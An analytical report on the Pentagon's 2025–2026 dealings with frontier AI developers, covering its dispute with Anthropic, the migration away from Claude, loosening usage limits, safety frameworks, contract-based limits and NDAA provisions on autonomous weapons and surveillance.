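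If Palantir lost its Pentagon contracts, insurers and other private businesses that buy its software would still need it. Few private buyers want the drones, munitions and surveillance towers that Anduril makes. Investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in 2026, about 66 times its defense revenue for the previous year, so its valuation depends largely on contracts it has yet to win.

Pfeffer and Salancik would expect companies in this position to try hard to influence the government, and Palantir and Anduril both do. In 2025 Palantir spent $4.4 million on lobbying, about double what it spent in 2020, and Anduril spent $1.7 million, about triple. Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced others in Ohio and Rhode Island, which gives more members of Congress a reason to support it. One of its former senior directors, Michael Obadal, became the Army's undersecretary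 in September 2025. He promised to give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most decisions affecting the company.

The frontier developers can turn down a military contract more easily than Anduril can, because they would give up only a small source of growth, while Anduril would be refusing its main customer. But this depends on the Pentagon treating the refusal as an ordinary business decision. Once Hegseth threatened Anthropic's suppliers and commercial customers, the company's low dependence on military revenue protected it much less.

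### The Pentagon's reliance on Claude

The Pentagon depended more on Anthropic than Anthropic did on the Pentagon's money. Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC article in Spanish, describes how the Pentagon had used Claude for intelligence analysis through Maven. According to Toh and Ayoub, it also used Claude to analyse intelligence and identify targets in the strikes on Iran that began on 28 February. Hegseth had announced the day before that Anthropic was a security risk.

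Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, has since called this reliance a mistake. According to Vincent, he told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", which would have been unwise even without a dispute, because the company with the best model can change from month to month or even week to week. This is a good reason to have several suppliers, whether or not Anthropic's limits were reasonable.

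In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, Claude was important and the Pentagon had no ready alternative, but Anthropic could withhold only new versions, not the copies already installed. Anthropic therefore had some bargaining power in a long negotiation, though much less than Michael feared, and the Pentagon had time to find replacements.

Officials also depended on the goodwill of people who build AI. Axios reported that some officials were furious about Amodei's public statement in February because they thought he was appealing to engineers at rival companies and feared this could "poison the well" for later work with the industry. Money alone won't solve this problem for the Pentagon, because skilled AI engineers have many other employers to choose from.

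### Replacing Claude

Replacing the AI model in a military system requires new approval, testing and staff training. For example, an intelligence office might have 40 routines in which Claude summarizes a batch of reports in a fixed format. A new model would first need approval for the office's network. Staff would then have to run old reports through both models, compare the results, and rewrite the instructions wherever the new model leaves something out or uses the wrong format. Analysts would also have to learn the new model's typical mistakes, which may differ from Claude's.

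In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer set a 180-day deadline. On 10 September, just after the deadline, Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90 percent of the work on classified systems had moved to other models and that he expected the rest to move that month. He said Palantir's work, including Maven, had moved "months ago".

The BBC reported on 5 October that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. A week later, Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). The process took just over seven months from Hegseth's announcement, about a month longer than the president had allowed.

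Sankar's claim about operations is hard to check. His company runs Maven and would not want to tell customers that a change of model had harmed Maven. Michael also had reason to say the transition had "been great". He said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. That may be true, but the users may have been comparing a new ChatGPT with an old Claude, because the department had been removing Anthropic's models instead of updating them.

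Another official was less positive about the Pentagon's unclassified tools. This person, who pays for Claude at home, told Vincent they can use it to do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official mainly blamed the lack of connections between GenAI.mil and other software, such as email. Claude might be no faster than Gemini under the same restrictions. The comparison suggests that the military needs better software connections as well as a good model, and that changing suppliers won't provide them.

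The migration shows that Claude could be replaced, but only slowly. A supplier that could switch off its model could do a lot of damage in seven months. The Pentagon avoided this because its copies of Claude kept running. OpenAI supplies its model through the cloud and says it controls its own filters, so a sudden break with OpenAI could be more disruptive unless the contract requires it to maintain service.

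### Where the Pentagon's dependence lies now

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their technology on classified networks. They included OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (xAI's owner), which develop frontier models that could replace Claude. The others included Nvidia, which is mainly a chip company, and Microsoft and Amazon, which mostly provide the computing on which other companies' models run. Among frontier developers, the Pentagon went from one supplier on its classified systems, Anthropic, to agreements with three.

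Having three suppliers shifts bargaining power towards the Pentagon. In February it could not immediately replace Anthropic if talks failed. Now a developer that asks for a new limit on military use has two competitors whose models are already approved, or close to it. The Pentagon can also compare the developers' prices and performance, while the developers have no other American military to sell to.

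The Pentagon gains this advantage only if it can move its work between models fairly cheaply. If one office builds all its work on ChatGPT and another on Gemini, the department has several suppliers, but each office still depends on one. Keeping a second model tested and ready for every important task would solve this, but the department would have to do much of the testing twice.

Having several models also does little to reduce the department's dependence on Palantir. Claude entered Maven through Palantir, and so did its replacements. The Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on Maven through 2029, almost three times its original budget, according to Toh and Ayoub. Palantir's software connects the military's data to the people who use it, and removing it would probably take much longer than replacing one of the models inside it. Some of Palantir's apparent competitors, including the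 drone makers Saildrone and Shield AI, also depend on its technology for key components. Toh and Ayoub worry that military AI may replace the old concentration of defense suppliers with a new one.

Parts of the government still use Anthropic's models. Civilian agencies can still buy Claude through GSA. Within the Pentagon, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Mythos for cyber defense while the rest of the department was removing Claude. It is unclear whether this continued after October. If it did, the Pentagon still depends on Anthropic for at least one job where officials would rather accept the supposed risk than use a different model.

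## Did the contracts change the developers' safety priorities?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had loosened their limits on military work before they signed with CDAO, so the 2025 agreements can't have caused those changes. The looser terms of early 2026 came about because the Pentagon demanded them from companies that were already its suppliers.

Critics say that military customers get developers to relax their limits on use and to shift safety work from accidents and misalignment (models pursuing goals that nobody intended) to security and rivalry with China. Defenders of the contracts answer that a developer that works with the military can keep safeguards that would otherwise disappear. The four cases support the claim about limits on use better than they support the claims about safety work and safeguards.

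### Four timelines

OpenAI relaxed its public rules in 2024 and its contract terms two years later.

| Date | OpenAI's rule, agreement or term | Effect on its limits |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Drops its ban on "military and warfare" | Looser |
| December 2024 | Announces anti-drone work with Anduril | Same written policy |
| June 2025 | Signs with CDAO under its ordinary usage policy | Same written policy |
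| February 2026 | Allows "all lawful purposes" on classified networks, with some exceptions | Looser |
| March 2026 | Adds a limit on surveillance with bought data | Tighter |

Anthropic moved in smaller steps, mostly by writing exceptions for particular customers.

| Date | Anthropic's rule, agreement or term | Effect on its limits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Explains its exceptions for selected agencies | Looser |
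| November 2024 | Offers Claude on Palantir's secret-level system | No announced change |
| June 2025 | Announces Claude Gov, which refuses less with classified material | Looser |
| July 2025 | Signs with CDAO | No known change |
| By January 2026 | Permits offensive cyber operations under its special military policy | Looser |
| February 2026 | Offers to drop most remaining limits, but keeps two | No deal |

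Google published its exclusions in 2018 and removed them all at once.

| Date | Google's rule, agreement or term | Effect on its limits |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Rules out AI for weapons and some surveillance | Tighter |
| February 2025 | Removes those exclusions | Looser |
| July 2025 | Signs with CDAO | No known change |
| February 2026 | Withdraws from a drone-swarm contest | Same policy, one project refused |
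| April 2026 | Allows any lawful purpose on classified networks | Looser |

xAI's record is too short to test the claim, because its limits on military use in 2025 are not public.

| Date | xAI's agreement or term | Effect on its limits |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Signs with CDAO | Not public |
| February 2026 | Accepts "all lawful use" at any level of classification | Probably looser |
| May 2026 | Its owner, SpaceX, signs a further classified agreement | Not public |

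The May agreement let the Pentagon expand its use of SpaceX's and OpenAI's tools from military scenarios to everyday operations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026).

The hope of military sales may have contributed to the changes that came before the CDAO agreements, but no evidence has emerged that the Pentagon demanded those changes.

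In a January 2026 memorandum, Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include "any lawful use" language. Within four months, xAI, OpenAI and Google had accepted some version of it, and the Pentagon had moved to exclude Anthropic for refusing. This is strong evidence that the Pentagon, as the customer, loosened the limits on military use. But it had signed with Anthropic six months before the memorandum, with both of the company's limits in force. A new Pentagon policy therefore caused the change, though a company that had stayed out of military work would have been much less exposed to it.

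Anthropic's earlier record is better evidence of gradual loosening. In June 2024 it still banned malicious cyber operations for government customers, but by January 2026 it apparently allowed the military to carry out offensive ones. No threat against Anthropic during that time has come to light. The company may have learned more about what its customers needed, or working with the military may have slowly changed its idea of a reasonable limit.

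### Competition, a new administration and China

Competition explains a lot of this. Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI announced defense work in late 2024, and Google changed its principles soon afterwards. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in March 2026 that he expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to tell the Pentagon "We'll do whatever you want". A developer that believes this has less reason to insist on strict terms, because the military could get the same work from a competitor.

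The change of administration explains less about the first round of changes. OpenAI and Anthropic rewrote their rules under Biden, whose officials were also planning the CDAO agreements. Google changed its rules two weeks after Trump took office, so the timing fits better, but a company of its size had probably been discussing the change for longer than that. Hegseth's January memorandum, however, was the new administration's policy, and it best explains the terms that followed.

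Beliefs about China may have mattered too. OpenAI and Google both argued that democracies should lead in AI, and people at both companies may have believed this more strongly as Chinese models improved. That belief is a reason to supply the military, but not to accept weaker limits on analysing Americans' location records, which have little to do with keeping up with China.

These explanations are hard to separate because they reinforce each other. If the Pentagon wants fewer limits, it can get them more easily when several companies compete for its work, and each company can tell its staff that the race with China makes the concession necessary.

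### How an arms race can lower safety standards

Shortly before the first CDAO agreement, Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute argued in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) that AI companies and safety organisations use a supposed arms race and speculative existential risks to justify lower standards than the military applies to other dangerous technology.

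Khlaaf and Myers West begin with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that engineers should measure how likely a system is to hurt people, and that society should decide, through elected representatives and regulators, how much of that risk to accept. For nuclear power he recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life. Starr did this work during an arms race with the Soviet Union, so Khlaaf and Myers West argue that a race with China doesn't justify skipping it.

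Once a society has set a threshold, engineers can test whether a system meets it. On one common scale of "safety integrity levels", a safety function may fail up to once in every ten times it is needed at the lowest level, and no more than once in 10,000 at the highest. A model that watches radar for incoming missiles and misses one in 200 would meet the second-lowest level but fall far short of the highest. An officer could learn almost nothing about this from the model's score on a general reasoning test, because the test doesn't involve radar.

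Khlaaf and Myers West say that AI developers have kept the vocabulary of safety engineering but changed its meaning. A "safety case" is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a specific use in a specific setting. Developers now use the term for claims such as that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", without quantifying the risk or specifying a setting. "Red-teaming" an AI model usually means provoking it into bad answers, which doesn't establish whether it meets a particular mission's requirements. Officials who recognise the terms may approve a system with only "a veneer of safety".

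Khlaaf and Myers West think the focus on alignment is part of the problem, because alignment concerns a model's goals rather than the harm it causes in a given job. On their view, a developer could double its alignment research and still sell the Pentagon a model that nobody had properly tested for intelligence analysis. Their complaint differs from the common one that defense work distracts developers from misalignment.

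The 2025 agreements partly bear them out, since they gave developers the task of forecasting the risks of their own models. But in 2026 the strongest push to accept more risk came from the Defense Department. Hegseth wrote that moving too slowly was a greater danger than imperfect alignment. Toh and Ayoub report that the Pentagon had sharply cut its department-wide work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's 2026 budget request proposed cutting funding for its operational testing office by two-thirds.

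Anthropic refused to supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons because it thought the model was not reliable enough. A safety engineer would give a similar reason, although Anthropic had never tested Claude for that use.

Khlaaf and Myers West argue mainly from history and engineering standards, so their paper is better at showing how priorities could shift than how much they have. To measure the shift, a researcher would have to compare a developer's work before and after it took on military customers. The researcher could count, for example, how many of its safety staff study foreign misuse and how many study the model's own errors. A company for comparison would be hard to find, because the leading American developers all have military customers now. Any shift might also be a reasonable response to models that have become much better at hacking.

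The usual defence of the contracts is that developers' expertise makes military use safer. This is a good argument when the danger comes from the model itself. For example, a developer may know that its model invents details when summarising very long documents, and can warn the analysts who depend on it. OpenAI says its safety researchers will help improve its classified system over time, and Anthropic offered to work with the Pentagon on the reliability of autonomous weapons.

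Developers know much less about what consequences an error would have in a particular operation, or how many errors the public would accept. Under Starr's division of labour, they have a large role as advisers, but someone else decides how much risk is acceptable.

### Whether safety frameworks cover military models

Each of the four developers has a framework for dealing with dangerous abilities in its most advanced models. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind the Frontier Safety Framework. xAI had published only a draft of its framework when it signed with CDAO.

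The developers' safety frameworks mostly address the risk that a model could help somebody make biological or chemical weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, or that it could escape human control. A model doesn't need any of those abilities to search purchased location data or rank targets for a drone strike. Anthropic and OpenAI dealt with surveillance and autonomous weapons in their usage policies and contracts, so a developer that gives up those restrictions can't rely on its safety framework to replace them.

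Anthropic has given some detail about government customers for the dangers that the frameworks do cover. In 2024 it limited its exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, and it later said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models. Its policy in July 2025 also let it give trusted users a model with reduced safeguards if other controls, such as user vetting and logging, gave equivalent protection. On a classified network the Pentagon would have to operate many of those controls, because Anthropic couldn't see what users asked or how risky Claude Gov rated each request.

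OpenAI does not mention the Preparedness Framework in its explanation of the February 2026 agreement. It promises not to supply models without safety training and says it was unwilling to remove important technical safeguards to improve performance on national security work. OpenAI could keep both promises without applying the framework, but it may also apply the framework routinely.

Published test results for commercial models are only partly useful for judging the versions the government uses. ChatGPT Gov ran on the same GPT-4o model as the commercial product, so tests of that model's knowledge of dangerous chemistry would still have applied. They would be much less informative about a customised model trained to refuse fewer requests. Google has agreed to adjust its filters when the government asks, so tests of Gemini's standard filters might not apply to the version an intelligence office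 uses. Anthropic gave no refusal rates when it announced Claude Gov, and OpenAI included no test results in its explanation of the classified agreement.

OpenAI says it can monitor use on classified networks by running and updating its own classifiers there. Anthropic could not monitor Claude Gov this way, and Google employees protested partly because their company would not be able to see what the military did with Gemini. xAI's monitoring arrangements are secret.

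### What a seat at the table achieved

Working with the Pentagon added protection only if a developer got it to accept a safeguard it would otherwise have done without. The best example is OpenAI's March amendment on purchased data. OpenAI's February terms had left such data largely unprotected, and the Pentagon agreed to new wording within days.

Much of the pressure came from outside, though. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed a letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. Tillipman attributes the amendment to this backlash. Having an agreement to amend helped OpenAI respond, but it might not have made changes without the criticism.

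OpenAI also asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer and to try to settle its dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth signed Anthropic's designation a few days later, and Google's terms, as reported in April, were weaker than OpenAI's. OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of developers, cloud companies and officials to discuss new AI abilities and privacy. The group would let the companies raise concerns regularly but would not oblige the department to act on them.

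Altman told OpenAI staff that they didn't get to make operational decisions, and that he hoped the company's models would be good enough for the government to keep working with it "even if our safety stack annoys them". If the government tolerates OpenAI's safeguards only because of the quality of its models, those safeguards may last only while its models are better than those of a more compliant competitor.

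Anthropic had worked on classified networks for more than a year before the dispute, and it kept its two limits until the Pentagon reopened the terms. Its experience and OpenAI's suggest that a developer can keep safeguards the Pentagon doesn't much mind, but they don't show that it can keep one the Pentagon strongly opposes.

### Contracts as a source of limits

Tillipman, the procurement scholar, thinks limits on military AI shouldn't depend on such negotiations. She argues in Lawfare that a contract is a poor substitute for public law on surveillance, lethal force and intelligence.

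A contract binds only the parties that sign it, and the public may never see it. A voter who wanted to know whether the Army could use AI to search Americans' location records would have had to read several secret agreements, and the answer might have differed from one model to another.

Enforcement is also weak, because a developer must first discover a breach, and its remedies usually come too late to prevent the harm. In wartime, the developer may not even be able to withdraw its product. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use government powers to keep Claude if Anthropic told the military to stop using it before a replacement was ready.

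The bargaining is unequal too. The government can end a standard contract for its own convenience or order changes to the work. In practice, it also decides what the law means at the moment of use. Tillipman illustrates how much this can matter with the word "intentionally" in OpenAI's March amendment. An analyst might ask a model to map a foreign smuggling network and get back detailed profiles of the smugglers' American relatives. The department could say it had complied because the analyst didn't set out to monitor those Americans.

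Contractual limits have some advantages. They can prohibit more than the law does, as with OpenAI's restriction on bought data, and the parties can agree on them in days, while Congress usually takes months or years. They can also give a developer the right to use technical controls, which stop a forbidden request before it does harm. Tillipman herself says OpenAI's safety stack may be the most meaningful protection available. In February 2026 Congress had not settled these questions, so a developer could only negotiate a limit, accept the Pentagon's terms or walk away.

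Contracts are therefore useful as a stopgap, although the D.C. Circuit's ruling has made it riskier for a supplier to insist on one. Emil Michael agrees with Tillipman that companies shouldn't set these rules. Toh and Mullins quote him objecting to military policy "in the hands of one private company". He would leave the rules to the Pentagon, while Tillipman wants Congress and the courts to decide them.

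### What Congress has passed and proposed

Congress mostly regulates military AI through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for fiscal year 2026. The main ones require the department to plan, test or report, and leave it free to decide what it uses frontier models for.

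One provision requires CDAO to lead a team that will write a standard method for assessing AI models by June 2027. The department must then assess its major systems by January 2028, about six months after the last of the four prototype agreements should have ended. A system counts as major if it has at least 500 users a year, so a targeting tool for 40 specialists might not be covered. Another provision requires the department to tell Congress within 30 days whenever it waives Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

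The act also directs the department to weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI down against the security risks when it writes cybersecurity rules for AI contractors. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with Hegseth's January memorandum, which had already put speed first. They suggest that Congress may have to press the department to weigh the two properly.

The dispute with Anthropic prompted stricter proposals. Within two weeks, Democratic senators were drafting limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Senator Adam Schiff's HALO Act would give a human commander the final say over what an autonomous weapon does, require records of how the military chose its targets, and prohibit some uses of AI for mass surveillance.

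On 10 June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put a milder version into its defense bill for fiscal year 2027. The bill would require that operators be able to supervise and stop an autonomous weapon, and that the department keep data on how the weapon selected targets. It would also create a database of failures and near misses and forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Liang notes that the bill still largely endorses lethal autonomous weapons.

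The committee kept the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". That standard doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A commander can study the area and send in a weapon, which may then operate by itself. The Senate text could therefore allow some of the weapons that Anthropic refused to support. It is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, so a developer worried about bulk analysis of Americans' data might still want its own contract term on that.

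The House version gives the Pentagon more discretion. It would allow the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying which human commanders are responsible for the use of force. President Trump had already ordered a rewrite of that policy, Directive 3000.09, within 90 days of 5 June. An amendment from Senator Mark Kelly would put the 2023 directive into law and effectively override that order, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). OpenAI's contract cites the same 2023 version, so the amendment would give every supplier's models a protection that OpenAI tried to secure for its own.

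*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its bill by mid-October, while the Senate's version was still the committee's text. Lawmakers were still arguing over the legislation on 12 November, when *Democrats push to remove US-Israel tech measure from defense bill* (Ioanes, 2026) reported a separate dispute about weapons technology.
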